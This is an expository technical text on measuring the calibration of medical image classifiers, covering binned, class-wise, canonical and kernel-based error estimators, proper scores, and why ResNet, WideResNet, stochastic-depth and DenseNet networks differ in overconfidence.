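A laboratory can compare a network's probabilities with the recorded diagnoses for held-out test images from new patients. Every measure of calibration groups images with similar predictions and compares the predicted probabilities with how often the diagnoses occurred. The measures differ in which probabilities they include and how they decide which predictions are similar.

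### Sorting predictions into bins

The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which covers top-label calibration. To calculate it, researchers sort the test images into bins by confidence, for example 50% to 60%, 60% to 70% and so on. In each bin m they compare the average confidence, conf(m), with the accuracy, acc(m). The ECE is the average gap, in which each bin counts in proportion to its n_m images out of the total N:

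ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) × |acc(m) − conf(m)|

Suppose a network classifies 60 of 100 test images with a confidence of 0.95 and gets 54 of them right, an accuracy of 0.90. It classifies the other 40 with a confidence of 0.70 and gets 24 right, an accuracy of 0.60. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.05 and 0.10, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

A reliability diagram plots the accuracy of each bin against its average confidence. The points lie on the diagonal if a network is calibrated and below it if the network is overconfident, as both networks are here. Unlike a single number, the diagram shows at which confidence levels a network is miscalibrated. It should also show how many images each bin holds, because a bin of five images can land far from the diagonal by chance.

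*Understanding Calibration of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Classification* (Sambyal, Niyaz and colleagues, 2023) describes several other measures that use the same bins. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, 0.10 in this example. It suits a clinic concerned about the worst case, although a nearly empty bin often determines it. The root mean square calibration error is the square root of the average squared gap, which is 0.074 here. The overconfidence error includes only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy and multiplies each gap by the confidence, which gives 0.0565. Readers comparing two papers need to check that both use the same definition of "calibration error".

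An ECE of 0.07 on 100 images is also weaker evidence of miscalibration than it seems. The formula counts every gap as positive, so chance errors in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. Even if the network were perfectly calibrated, with true accuracies of 0.95 and 0.70 in the two bins, samples of 60 and 40 images would give an average ECE of about 0.036. With 10,000 images in the same two bins, that average would fall to about 0.004.

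### Where bins go wrong

With too few bins, opposite errors can cancel. Suppose a network gives 50 images a confidence of 0.62 and gets 34 right (an accuracy of 0.68), and gives another 50 a confidence of 0.68 and gets 31 right (an accuracy of 0.62). It is underconfident on the first group and overconfident on the second, both by 0.06. A bin from 0.6 to 0.7 holds both groups, and its average confidence and accuracy are both 0.65, so the ECE is zero. Splitting the bin at 0.65 would separate the groups and raise the ECE to 0.06.

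With too many bins, chance variation in the accuracy of each bin inflates the ECE. In the extreme case, each bin holds one image and its accuracy is either 0 or 1. If a perfectly calibrated network has a confidence of 0.70 on every image, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.30 for the 70% of images it gets right and 0.70 for the 30% it gets wrong, which gives an ECE of 0.42.

A common default is 15 bins of equal width, as Gruber and Bach (2024) note in *Optimizing Estimators of Squared Calibration Errors in Classification*. Deep networks tend to give most images a confidence close to 100%, so a few crowded bins at the top largely determine the result. An alternative is to give every bin the same number of images. DermaMNIST has 2,005 test images, so 15 such bins hold about 134 each. At an accuracy of 80%, the standard error in each bin is 3.5 percentage points, and even a perfectly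 calibrated network could have an ECE of 0.02 to 0.03. ECE differences of about 0.01 between two networks therefore mean little on a test set of this size.

### Class-wise and canonical error

Even when the bins work well, the ECE covers only the first-ranked diagnosis. Suppose a network gives every lesion in a large group a probability of 0.6 for a mole, 0.3 for melanoma and 0.1 for keratosis, but biopsies show frequencies of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The top-label error is zero because the confidence of 0.6 matches the frequency of moles, even though the risks of melanoma and keratosis are swapped.

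This can change how patients are treated. A clinic that considers a missed melanoma five times as bad as a needless biopsy would biopsy lesions when the forecast probability of melanoma exceeds about 17%, so it would biopsy every lesion with a forecast of 30%. If only 100 of 1,000 such lesions are melanomas, 900 of the biopsies are needless, for a loss of 900 units, where one unit is the harm of a needless biopsy. Sending everyone home would miss 100 melanomas, for a loss of 500 units.

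Class-wise error reveals the mistake because it is calculated separately for each diagnosis. In this group the errors are 0 for moles, 0.2 for melanoma and 0.2 for keratosis. Some papers add these errors and others average them, so the same network could score 0.4 or 0.13. An average can also hide errors on a rare diagnosis. Dermatofibromas make up 1.1% of HAM10000, so a network that always gives them a probability of zero has an error of only 0.011 for that diagnosis. For a skin clinic, the error for melanoma alone is more informative than the average.

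Even zero class-wise error does not guarantee that the whole forecast is right. Suppose that a network gives four different forecasts equally often:

| Forecast (mole, melanoma, keratosis) | True frequencies | Sum of absolute differences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.2, 0.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.0, 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.2 |

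Among all lesions with a melanoma probability of 0.1, 10% are melanomas, and the other probabilities are also right on average. Both the top-label and the class-wise error are zero. But a lesion with the first forecast has a 20% risk of melanoma, while one with the second has none. Class-wise calibration is enough to make expected losses correct for a clinic that looks only at the melanoma probability, but not for a decision that depends on several probabilities at once.

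Canonical error covers the full forecast. Let f(x) be the forecast for image x, and let y be the label, written as a list with a 1 for the true diagnosis and 0 for the others. Then E[y | f(x)] is the list of true frequencies among all images with that forecast, and the canonical calibration error is

CE = E ‖E[y | f(x)] − f(x)‖

The outer E averages over images. In the L1 version, the double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. The forecast with the swapped risks has an L1 error of 0 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4.

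L1 canonical error runs from 0 to 2. It reaches 2 when a network always gives 100% to a wrong diagnosis, because the forecast is then too high by 1 for that diagnosis and, in total, too low by 1 for the others. Top-label error runs only from 0 to 1, and it can never exceed half the canonical error. To see why, let d_k be the true frequency of diagnosis k minus its predicted probability, for one forecast, and number the diagnoses so that the first-ranked one is 1. The true frequencies and the predicted probabilities both add up to one, so the differences add up to zero, and d_1 is minus the sum of all the others. Therefore

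|d_1| ≤ |d_2| + … + |d_K|

Adding |d_1| to both sides gives 2|d_1| ≤ |d_1| + |d_2| + … + |d_K|, where the right-hand side is the canonical error for that forecast. Top-label error also pools all forecasts with the same confidence, which can cancel differences but cannot enlarge them, so the bound holds for the whole test set.

If the true canonical error is 0.4, the top-label error can therefore be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Canonical error and ordinary ECE are on different scales, so a canonical score of 0.4 for one network and an ECE of 0.04 for another do not show that the first is ten times worse.

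### Replacing bins with kernel weights

Binning can in principle measure canonical error too. With three diagnoses, every forecast is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty in one diagnosis, and dividing each side into ten parts produces 100 small triangles. The same division produces a million cells with seven diagnoses and ten million with eight. DermaMNIST's 2,005 test images would leave nearly all of these cells empty, and most of the occupied cells would hold a single image.

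The 2022 estimator of Popordanoska and colleagues, called ECE-KDE after kernel density estimation, has no cells. For each test image, it averages the labels of all the other test images, with more weight on those whose forecasts are similar. The weight comes from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to one. When the estimator calculates the true frequencies for image j, the weight of another image i is

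w_ij = C_i × f_1(x_j)^(f_1(x_i)/h) × … × f_K(x_j)^(f_K(x_i)/h)

Here f_k(x) is the probability of diagnosis k, h is a positive number called the bandwidth, and C_i is a constant that makes the distribution around image i's forecast integrate to one. The distribution peaks at that forecast.

With a bandwidth of 0.1 and a lesion whose forecast is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), another lesion with the same forecast has a weight of 14.0, one with (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) has a weight of 1.6, and one with (0.9, 0.1, 0) has a weight of 4.0. If these three lesions were a melanoma, a keratosis and a mole, in that order, the weighted average of their diagnoses would be 72% melanoma, 8% keratosis and 20% mole. Three lesions are far too few, and in practice the average covers the whole test set.

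The estimated frequencies for image j, and the resulting calibration error over n test images, are

ŷ_j = Σ_{i≠j} w_ij y_i / Σ_{i≠j} w_ij

ECE-KDE = (1/n) × Σ_j ‖ŷ_j − f(x_j)‖

The sums leave out image j itself, because its own label would usually have one of the largest weights and would distort the average.

The bandwidth determines how quickly the weights fall as forecasts become less alike. In the example above, the lesion with the identical forecast counts nine times as much as the one with the swapped risks. At a bandwidth of 0.01, it would count about 3.5 billion times as much. Popordanoska and colleagues try a list of bandwidths. For each bandwidth, they leave out one image's forecast, build a smooth density from the rest, and compute the density at the omitted forecast. They repeat this for every image and keep the bandwidth that makes the omitted forecasts most likely overall. They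 don't use the labels to choose the bandwidth, although its purpose is to average labels well.

The number of weights grows with the square of the number of images. A computer can calculate the roughly four million weights for 2,005 images in almost no time, but 100,000 images require ten billion. The formula is also differentiable, so researchers can use it as a penalty during training, where the amount of computation depends only on the size of each small batch.

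The estimator is consistent, meaning it approaches the true error as the test set grows, if the density of the forecasts changes smoothly. On a finite test set it is biased, partly because ŷ_j is a ratio of two estimates. Such a ratio can be wrong on average even when its numerator and denominator are both right on average. This bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Popordanoska and colleagues write the ratio as a series, estimate its leading error terms and subtract them, which leaves a bias that shrinks in proportion to 1/n². However, they used the uncorrected version in their training experiments. Both versions still have chance error, which shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n.

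The researchers tested ECE-KDE on artificial forecasts. They drew random lists of probabilities and sharpened them so that many lay near certainty, as a real network's do. They then drew each label from its list, which made the forecasts perfectly calibrated. Finally, they sharpened the lists again without changing the labels, which made the forecasts overconfident by an amount they could calculate exactly. ECE-KDE converged to this true error with both four and eight classes, while the binned estimates were still poor with 20,000 points.

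The advantage disappears with three classes. When the researchers trained 120 small networks on three classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, both estimators had errors of similar size. The researchers had no independent true value for comparison, so they used ECE-KDE on 3,000 test images as the reference, which if anything should favour ECE-KDE. The case for kernel weights therefore rests on problems with more classes, such as the seven of DermaMNIST and the eight of Kather 2016.

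### Why small test sets inflate the kernel estimate

Consistency only guarantees that an estimate approaches the true value as the test set grows, and medical test sets are small. Zhou, Popordanoska and Blaschko (2026), in *Bandwidth Selection in Kernel Density Estimation for Model Calibration*, find that the bandwidth rule two of them helped introduce in 2022 picks bandwidths that are much too narrow, and increasingly so as the number of images grows. The weighted average then nearly equals the nearest neighbour's label.

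The effect can be large even for a perfectly calibrated network. Suppose the forecast is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and ŷ_j is the label of one neighbour with the same forecast. That label contains a single 1 and two 0s, so it is never close to the forecast. For a diagnosis with probability p, the average distance between label and forecast is 2p(1 − p), which gives 0.48, 0.42 and 0.18 for the three diagnoses. The estimated canonical error is their sum, 1.08, although the true error is zero. Averaging the labels of ten such neighbours would reduce the estimate to about 0.3, and averaging a hundred to about 0.1.

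In the three-class CIFAR-10 tests, the 2022 rule typically gave a bandwidth of 0.001 for 100 images and 0.0001 for larger samples. With a bandwidth of 0.0001, the weights around a probability of 0.6 fall off within about half a percentage point. Few images in a test set of one or two thousand will match each other that closely on seven or eight probabilities, except where the network is nearly certain. An ECE-KDE of a few tenths on such a test set may therefore be partly noise. This noise is largest for networks that spread their probabilities widely and smallest for those that are nearly always certain, so it can distort a comparison between networks even if both estimates use the same images.

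A bandwidth that is too wide averages the labels of lesions with quite different forecasts, much as a wide bin does, so real differences can cancel out.

### The Brier score and log loss

Two older measures need no bins, bandwidth or neighbours. The Brier score is the squared distance between the forecast and the label, and the log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true diagnosis:

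Brier = Σ_k (y_k − p_k)²

Log loss = −log p_true

Researchers average both over the test set. Log loss is the same quantity as cross-entropy, the standard training loss. Consider the earlier photograph with probabilities of 82% for naevus, 11% for melanoma and 7% for keratosis. If it shows a naevus, the Brier score is 0.05 and the log loss is 0.20. If it shows a melanoma, they are 1.47 and 2.2. Doubling the logits lowers the melanoma probability to 1.8%, and the scores for a melanoma become 1.92 and 4.0. The Brier score cannot exceed 2, while the log loss has no upper limit, so one confident mistake can dominate the log loss of a small test set. (For problems with two classes, some papers score only one of the two probabilities, which halves the Brier score.)

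Both are proper scores, which means that a forecaster gets the best average result by stating the true probabilities. They reward accuracy as well as calibration, and it is possible to separate the two. Let R be the list of true frequencies among the images with a given forecast, so that R = E[y | f(x)]. The average Brier score then splits into

E‖f(x) − y‖² = E‖R − f(x)‖² + E[Σ_k R_k (1 − R_k)]

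where the double bars with a square mean the sum of squared differences. The first term is the squared canonical calibration error. The second is the refinement, which is zero only if every group of images with the same forecast contains a single diagnosis. Refinement is an error in this sense, so a lower value is better.

In the group with the swapped risks, the calibration term is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. The refinement term is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.54, so the average Brier score is 0.62. Correcting the forecast would remove the calibration term. The network would have to find features that distinguish the lesions in the group from one another to reduce the refinement term.

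For log loss, the calibration term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The refinement term is the entropy of R, which measures how mixed the diagnoses are. The squared calibration error ranges from 0 to 2, but the Kullback–Leibler version has no upper limit.

The Brier score is the sum of the squared calibration error and refinement. Refinement cannot be negative, so the squared calibration error is at most the Brier score, and a good Brier score therefore limits miscalibration. Low calibration error alone does not make a model useful. The model that gives every lesion HAM10000's class frequencies has no calibration error, but its refinement, and thus its Brier score, is 0.52. A network with a calibration term of 0.05 and a refinement of 0.30 would be worse calibrated but far more useful, with a Brier score of 0.35.

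### Accuracy and calibration need not conflict

There is no mathematical trade-off between calibration error and refinement. A network that assigned the true probability to each diagnosis for every image would have zero calibration error, the lowest refinement the images allow, and the highest possible accuracy.

An imperfect network can also become calibrated without losing accuracy. Replacing each forecast with the true frequencies R among the images that received it reduces the calibration error to zero and leaves the refinement unchanged. Accuracy cannot fall, because for each group of images with the same forecast, the corrected network ranks the most frequent diagnosis first. If a group with the forecast (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) has true frequencies of (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), accuracy in that group doubles from 30% to 60%.

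This proves only that a better pair of results exists. Researchers may not be able to reach it, because nobody knows R exactly and a correction fitted to a few hundred images can make the results worse. It is also easy to improve calibration by discarding information, as the class-frequency model does. No mathematical law requires accurate networks to be badly calibrated, so if they are in some comparison, the cause must lie in how the researchers built, trained or tested them.

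### Choosing an estimator

Splitting a measured loss into calibration and refinement requires an estimate of the true frequencies R, which are unknown. Popordanoska, Gruber and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent and Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors*, estimate R with the kernel-weighted average ŷ_j and extend the method to all proper scores. One can either insert ŷ_j directly into the formula for the calibration term or estimate the refinement and subtract it from the measured loss. They proved their guarantees for subtraction, but the direct calculation did even better on artificial data. The bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and the more precise correction from 2022 does not carry over to the general case.

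In their experiments, the better correction method could depend on which error was measured. They compared temperature scaling with isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function to the probabilities, on ordinary photographs and averaged the results over five training runs. For the network PreResNet164 on CIFAR-10, temperature scaling reduced the Kullback–Leibler error by 42% and isotonic regression reduced it by 24%. But isotonic regression reduced the squared error by 38%, compared with 32% for temperature scaling. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, isotonic regression reduced the squared error of all six networks but increased the Kullback–Leibler error of five.

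Several methods now use the labels to choose the bandwidth or the number of bins. Risk alignment, proposed by Zhou and colleagues, starts from the split into calibration and refinement. When noise in ŷ_j makes the calibration term too large, it makes the refinement term too small by the same amount, so their sum stays nearly right. The method adds the two estimated terms for each image, compares the sum with that image's actual loss, and picks the bandwidth with the smallest total difference. This favours wider bandwidths, and Zhou and colleagues report more reliable estimates than with the 2022 rule across several architectures and datasets.

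Gruber and Bach instead test estimators on pairs of images. The squared difference between one forecast and its label mixes miscalibration with the randomness of the label. For two independent images, this randomness averages out of the product of their errors, leaving the product of their calibration gaps. An estimator that predicts these products well on held-out images should also estimate the calibration error well. The researchers used 80% of each test set to tune the estimators and the remaining 20% for the final measurement.

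No estimator was best in every test. For top-label error, the kernel estimator was the worst on all five CIFAR-10 networks, though only barely on one. It was also the worst for a vision transformer (a newer type of network than a CNN) on DermaMNIST, with a prediction error of 7.8 against about 6.0 for the binned estimators and two new ones. Gruber and Bach had tuned the bandwidth with their own method, so the 2022 rule for choosing it cannot fully explain these poor results. ECE-KDE is mainly meant for canonical error, and there it matched or beat the new estimators on some of the CIFAR-100 networks. The differences were often smaller than the error bars, and the researchers caution that their test may not be sensitive enough to rank good estimators. Still, these results give no reason to prefer kernels to bins for an ordinary top-label ECE on skin images.

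In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) fit a correction to one part of the test images and measure how much it improves the forecasts on the rest, instead of estimating the size of each gap. The calibration error equals the improvement from the best possible correction. No fitted correction can do better than that, so on average the estimate never exceeds the true error. Estimators that fit and measure on the same images tend to overestimate the error, because they count chance patterns in the labels as miscalibration.

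For L1 error, only the direction of the correction matters. In the group with the swapped risks, a good correction lowers the melanoma probability, raises the keratosis probability and leaves the mole probability unchanged. For each held-out lesion, the estimator subtracts the forecast from the label for the two diagnoses that the correction changes, reverses the sign for melanoma because the correction lowers it, and adds the two results. A keratosis contributes 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2, a melanoma −0.7 − 0.1 = −0.8, and a mole 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. With true frequencies of 0.3 for keratosis, 0.1 for melanoma and 0.6 for moles, the average is 0.36 − 0.08 + 0.12 = 0.4, which equals the canonical error. A correction in the wrong direction would give −0.4, which shows how a poor correction makes the estimate too low.

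On test problems with a known answer, V-ECE was among the most accurate of 17 estimators for two classes and the most accurate of five for more than two. Berta and colleagues prove that no estimator can be right on average in every case, even in the simplest setting. A cautious researcher could report V-ECE beside a kernel estimate. If both are high, noise in the kernel weights is unlikely to be the cause.

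### What to report

Sambyal and colleagues argue that no single measure gives a complete picture and that researchers should use several together. The examples above support them, since zero top-label error can accompany a dangerous melanoma forecast, and zero canonical error can accompany a useless model. Several measures also give researchers more chances to pick a flattering one, so they should name the main measure before they see the results. A useful report on a network with seven or eight diagnoses would follow these steps:

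- Give accuracy and balanced accuracy beside the Brier score and log loss. These require no choice of bins or bandwidth, so other laboratories can reproduce them exactly.
- Give the top-label ECE with the number and type of bins, and show a reliability diagram with the number of images in each bin. Repeat the calculation with a few other numbers of bins.
- Give the class-wise error for each dangerous diagnosis separately, and state whether any overall figure is a sum or an average.
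- If canonical error is included, name the estimator, the version (L1 or squared), the bandwidth and the rule that selected it.
- Estimate how high each measure would be for a perfectly calibrated network. To do this, draw artificial labels from the network's own probabilities many times and recalculate the measure each time. If the real result lies within the range of the artificial ones, the test set is too small to show miscalibration.
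- Give bootstrap intervals. A bootstrap draws a new test set of the same size from the original, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the measure. The middle 95% of the results from many draws gives an interval. Popordanoska and colleagues used 100 draws on the medical images and 10 on CIFAR-10, and ten are too few to locate the ends of a 95% interval. The draws should select whole patients or slides, not single images. A kernel estimator must also leave out every copy of an image when it averages that image's neighbours, or the image's own label will re-enter the estimate.
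- Train each network several times from different random starting points and report the spread. A bootstrap shows only how much the result depends on the choice of test images. Five runs, as in the 2023 experiments, give at least a rough idea of how much it depends on luck in training.

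## How the four networks are built and why their confidence could differ

Popordanoska and colleagues compare ResNet, ResNet with stochastic depth, WideResNet and DenseNet, four CNN designs from 2015 and 2016, when researchers were looking for ways to train CNNs with many layers. The designs differ greatly in size and in how the output of one layer reaches later ones. The versions below suit small images, and the first number in each name is the number of layers.

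### ResNet-110: adding a correction to the input

Each filter in a convolutional layer produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter responds at each position in the image. The next layer takes these maps as input. The numbers inside the filters are the network's weights, which make up nearly all of its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, started from a puzzle. A plain network with 56 layers made more errors than one with 20, even on the images used for training. In principle the deeper network should do at least as well, because its extra layers could simply pass on their input unchanged, but training failed to find that solution. He and colleagues therefore made it easy to find. In their residual block, two convolutional layers compute a correction F(x) to the input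 x, while a skip connection carries x around them and adds it back:

y = F(x) + x

If a block works best when it leaves its input unchanged, training only has to push F(x) towards zero. On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, skip connections reduced the error of a 34-layer network from 28.5% to 25.0% without adding any parameters.

ResNet-110 has one initial convolutional layer, 54 residual blocks with two layers each, and a final layer that produces the logits. The first 18 blocks have 16 filters per layer, the next 18 have 32, and the last 18 have 64. Each time the number of filters doubles, the width and height of the feature maps halve, from 32 × 32 to 16 × 16 to 8 × 8. The network then averages each of the last 64 feature maps, and every logit is a weighted sum of those 64 averages. The network has 1.7 million parameters, about three-quarters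 of them in the last 18 blocks.

Adding layers eventually stops improving accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet with 1,202 layers had an error below 0.1% on the training images but 7.93% on the test images, compared with an average test error of 6.61% for ResNet-110. He and colleagues attributed the higher test error to overfitting, in which a network fits details of the training images that do not recur in new ones.

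### Stochastic depth: skipping blocks at random

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth*, kept the ResNet design and changed only how they trained it. For each small batch of training images, they switched off a random set of blocks, leaving just the skip connections in their place. With L blocks in total, block ℓ stays active with probability

p_ℓ = 1 − (ℓ / L) × (1 − p_L)

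where p_L is the survival probability of the last block, which they set to 0.5. In a network with 54 blocks, the first block is active in 99% of training steps, the 27th in 75% and the last in 50%. The early blocks survive more often because all the later ones build on the simple features they extract.

The average number of active blocks is the sum of these probabilities. With p_L = 0.5, each one equals 1 − ℓ/(2L). The numbers from 1 to L add up to L(L + 1)/2, so the sum is

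L − (L + 1)/4 = (3L − 1)/4

For 54 blocks this gives 161/4, or about 40. Training therefore takes roughly a quarter less time.

At test time, all 54 blocks are active, and the network multiplies each block's correction by its survival probability. The last block took part in half of the training steps, so the network halves its correction. The network has the same layers and 1.7 million parameters as an ordinary ResNet-110, so these two give the cleanest comparison among the four. Stochastic depth lowered the error on CIFAR-10 from 6.41% to 5.25% but raised it slightly on ImageNet, from 21.8% to 22.0%.

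### WideResNet-28-10: fewer layers with more filters

Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016) argue in *Wide Residual Networks* that skip connections let the training signal travel around a block as well as through it, so many blocks may contribute very little. They therefore used fewer, wider blocks. A widening factor k multiplies the number of filters. WideResNet-28-10 has only 12 residual blocks, but with k = 10 its layers have 160, 320 and 640 filters, compared with 16, 32 and 64 in ResNet-110.

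The number of parameters in a network grows with k², where k is the factor by which its layers are widened, because each layer has k times as many filters and each filter covers k times as many input maps. In a 40-layer network, the number rises from 0.6 million at k = 1 to 2.2, 8.9 and 35.7 million at k = 2, 4 and 8. WideResNet-28-10 has 36.5 million parameters. One of its widest layers has 3.7 million, more than twice as many as all of ResNet-110.

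### DenseNet-40: keeping every earlier feature map

A residual block adds its output to its input, so later layers receive only the total. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks*, stacked the maps side by side instead:

x_ℓ = H_ℓ([x_0, x_1, …, x_{ℓ−1}])

The square brackets stand for the stack of all earlier maps. H_ℓ standardises these maps, sets negative values to zero, and then applies a convolution. Because every earlier map remains available, a layer does not have to reproduce what previous layers computed, so it can be very narrow.

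DenseNet-40 starts with 16 maps and has three dense blocks of 12 layers. Each layer in a block adds just 12 maps, so the last layer of the first block receives 16 + 11 × 12 = 148 maps, and the third block ends with 16 + 36 × 12 = 448, from which the final layer computes the logits. Transition layers between the blocks halve the width and height of the maps. The network has only 1.0 million parameters.

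| Network | Filters per layer | Parameters | Weight decay | Error on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 16, 32, 64 | 1.7 million | 0.0001 | 6.61% |
| ResNet-110, stochastic depth | 16, 32, 64 | 1.7 million | 0.0001 | 5.25% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 160, 320, 640 | 36.5 million | 0.0005 | 4.00% |
| DenseNet-40 | 12 | 1.0 million | 0.0001 | 5.24% |

The error rates come from the paper that introduced each network. They are the mean of five training runs for ResNet-110, the median of five runs for WideResNet, and single results for the other two. Weight decay, a training setting that keeps the weights small, matters as much for calibration as the architecture does.

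### How a network becomes overconfident

All four networks normally train on cross-entropy, a proper score, so the true probabilities should give the lowest average loss. This training still produces miscalibrated networks because, as Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) note in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, the guarantee holds for unlimited data. A real training set is finite, and a large network can learn to classify nearly all of it correctly.

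Once that has happened, the network can still reduce its loss by making its logits larger. Suppose training multiplies all the logits for one image by a growing number s. The loss for that image then changes at the rate

Σ_k p_k z_k − z_true

where the z_k are the original logits and the p_k are the current probabilities. The first term is a weighted average of the logits. If the true diagnosis has the largest logit, that average must be smaller, so the rate is negative and the loss keeps falling however large s becomes. If the earlier photograph, with logits of 3, 1 and 0.5, shows a naevus, doubling the logits reduces the loss from 0.20 to 0.025, and tripling them reduces it to 0.003.

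On new images, some of the network's answers are wrong, and larger logits make those errors much more costly. Consider a network that chooses between two diagnoses, is right on every training image and on 80% of new ones, and has the same confidence throughout:

| Confidence | Loss on training images | Loss on new images |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.93 |

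Training moves this network down the table because only the values in the middle column affect the weights. Its accuracy on new images stays at 80% throughout.

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues recorded something similar in a real network, a 110-layer ResNet with stochastic depth trained on CIFAR-100. After 250 epochs, they cut the learning rate tenfold, and both the test error and the log loss on test images dropped at once. The log loss then rose again while the error kept falling, from 29% to 27%. In another CIFAR-100 training run, the temperature needed to correct the logits rose throughout training, as expected if the logits were growing too large.

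Guo and colleagues describe this as a gain in accuracy that makes the network's probabilities less reliable. That fairly describes what happened during training, but accuracy and reliable probabilities need not conflict, since dividing all the logits by one positive number afterwards leaves the accuracy unchanged. The algebra shows that training pushes the logits to grow, and the training curves are consistent with this. Determining how much of the difference between two architectures this explains takes experiments that vary one feature at a time.

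### What could strengthen or limit the effect

Size is a likely reason for networks to differ in confidence. A bigger network can fit its training images more completely, after which it can reduce the loss only by becoming more confident. Guo and colleagues tested the effect of size on CIFAR-100 by varying the depth of ResNets with 64 filters per layer and the number of filters in a 14-layer ResNet. ECE grew substantially with both depth and width, even where the error fell. These experiments varied size directly, but the proposed reason is still an interpretation, and the researchers write that they "cannot claim causality".

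Size may also matter less once every network is large enough to fit the training set. Popordanoska and colleagues trained on 4,000 tissue tiles, so DenseNet-40 has about 250 parameters per tile and WideResNet-28-10 has more than 9,000. Both networks are probably large enough to fit nearly all the tiles.

Weight decay works in the opposite direction. It adds a penalty to the loss, proportional to the sum of the squared weights, so that increasing the logits has a cost. A toy network with a single weight w shows the balance. If w is the gap between the correct logit and the only other one, and the network is right on every training image, training minimises

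log(1 + e^(−w)) + (λ/2) × w²

where λ is the strength of the decay. The minimum lies where 1 − p = λw, with p the confidence. At λ = 0.0001, confidence settles at 99.93%. At 0.0005 it is 99.7%, and at 0.01 it is 96.6%. A real network has millions of weights, so these figures aren't predictions, but they show why logits stop growing at all and why stronger decay stops them sooner.

Experiments support this fairly well. Guo and colleagues varied the weight decay of a 110-layer ResNet and found that calibration kept improving well past the setting that gave the best accuracy. *Revisiting Explicit Regularization in Neural Networks for Well-Calibrated Predictive Uncertainty* (2020) reports that stronger decay improved the log-likelihood up to a value of about 0.001, but at 0.003 the penalty overwhelmed the training signal and the weights collapsed. *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application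 to Object Detection* (2023) also reports that networks with large weights tended to be less well calibrated. The WideResNet recipe combines by far the most parameters with five times the weight decay. These influences oppose each other, and it is hard to predict which will have the larger effect.

The role of batch normalisation is much less clear. It standardises each feature map's values across a batch of images to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then applies a learned scale and shift. Guo and colleagues found that adding it to a six-layer CNN made calibration worse while slightly improving accuracy, at both low and high learning rates, but they did not establish why.

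One possible reason is that batch normalisation weakens weight decay. Doubling all the weights of a convolutional layer doubles its output, but it also doubles the standard deviation by which batch normalisation then divides that output. The result is unchanged, so shrinking those weights does not limit the logits. This is conjecture, and it could not explain a difference among these four networks because all of them use batch normalisation.

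Random dropping could limit overconfidence by making the training images harder to fit, since a network missing a quarter of its blocks will classify fewer images with near certainty. Huang, Sun and colleagues also interpret the method as training an enormous collection of networks of different depths that share weights. Averaging the probabilities of several networks tends to lower confidence where they disagree, but the finished ResNet runs only once, with every block scaled down, and averages no probabilities. The analogy alone therefore does not prove that its confidence will be lower.

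DenseNet's designers argue that it is less prone to overfitting because it uses parameters economically, and their results lend this some support. On CIFAR-100, DenseNet-40 and a ResNet with stochastic depth had almost the same error (24.4% and 24.6%) when the researchers enlarged the training set with shifted and mirrored copies. Without those copies, the errors were 27.6% and 37.8%. The comparison isn't clean, because DenseNet also used dropout (randomly switching off single values inside the network) in the second test. The results also measure only accuracy, so any benefit of concatenation for calibration remains a guess.

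### The four families on CIFAR

Guo and colleagues also measured the ECE of all four families and of LeNet, a five-layer CNN from 1998. They used 15 bins and 10,000 test images.

| Network | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 error | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 15.6% | 0.030 | 44.9% | 0.049 |
| ResNet-110 | 6.2% | 0.046 | 27.8% | 0.165 |
| ResNet-110, stochastic depth | 5.6% | 0.041 | 24.9% | 0.127 |
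| Wide ResNet-32 | 7.0% | 0.045 | 28.0% | 0.150 |
| DenseNet-40 | 5.9% | 0.033 | 26.5% | 0.104 |

The paper became famous for showing that LeNet, the least accurate network, is also the best calibrated. Work on calibration came to open routinely with its claim that "modern neural networks, unlike those from a decade ago, are poorly calibrated."

Among the four newer networks, however, DenseNet and the ResNet with stochastic depth each Pareto-dominate the ordinary ResNet and the Wide ResNet on both datasets, meaning they are at least as good in both accuracy and calibration and better in one of them. The ResNet with stochastic depth has a lower error than DenseNet but a higher ECE. Similarly, the ordinary ResNet has a slightly lower error than the Wide ResNet but a higher ECE.

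The ECE figures also depend on each network's error rate. Confidence cannot exceed 100%, so a network that is overconfident at every level has an ECE no larger than its error rate. On CIFAR-100, the ordinary ResNet's ECE is 59% of that maximum, compared with 51% with stochastic depth, 54% for the Wide ResNet, 39% for DenseNet and 11% for LeNet. Stochastic depth therefore reduced both the number of errors and the overconfidence relative to the errors that remained. Since the ResNet has the same architecture with and without stochastic depth, this is reasonable evidence that randomly dropping layers helps, though Guo and colleagues give one figure per network and no spread over repeated training runs.

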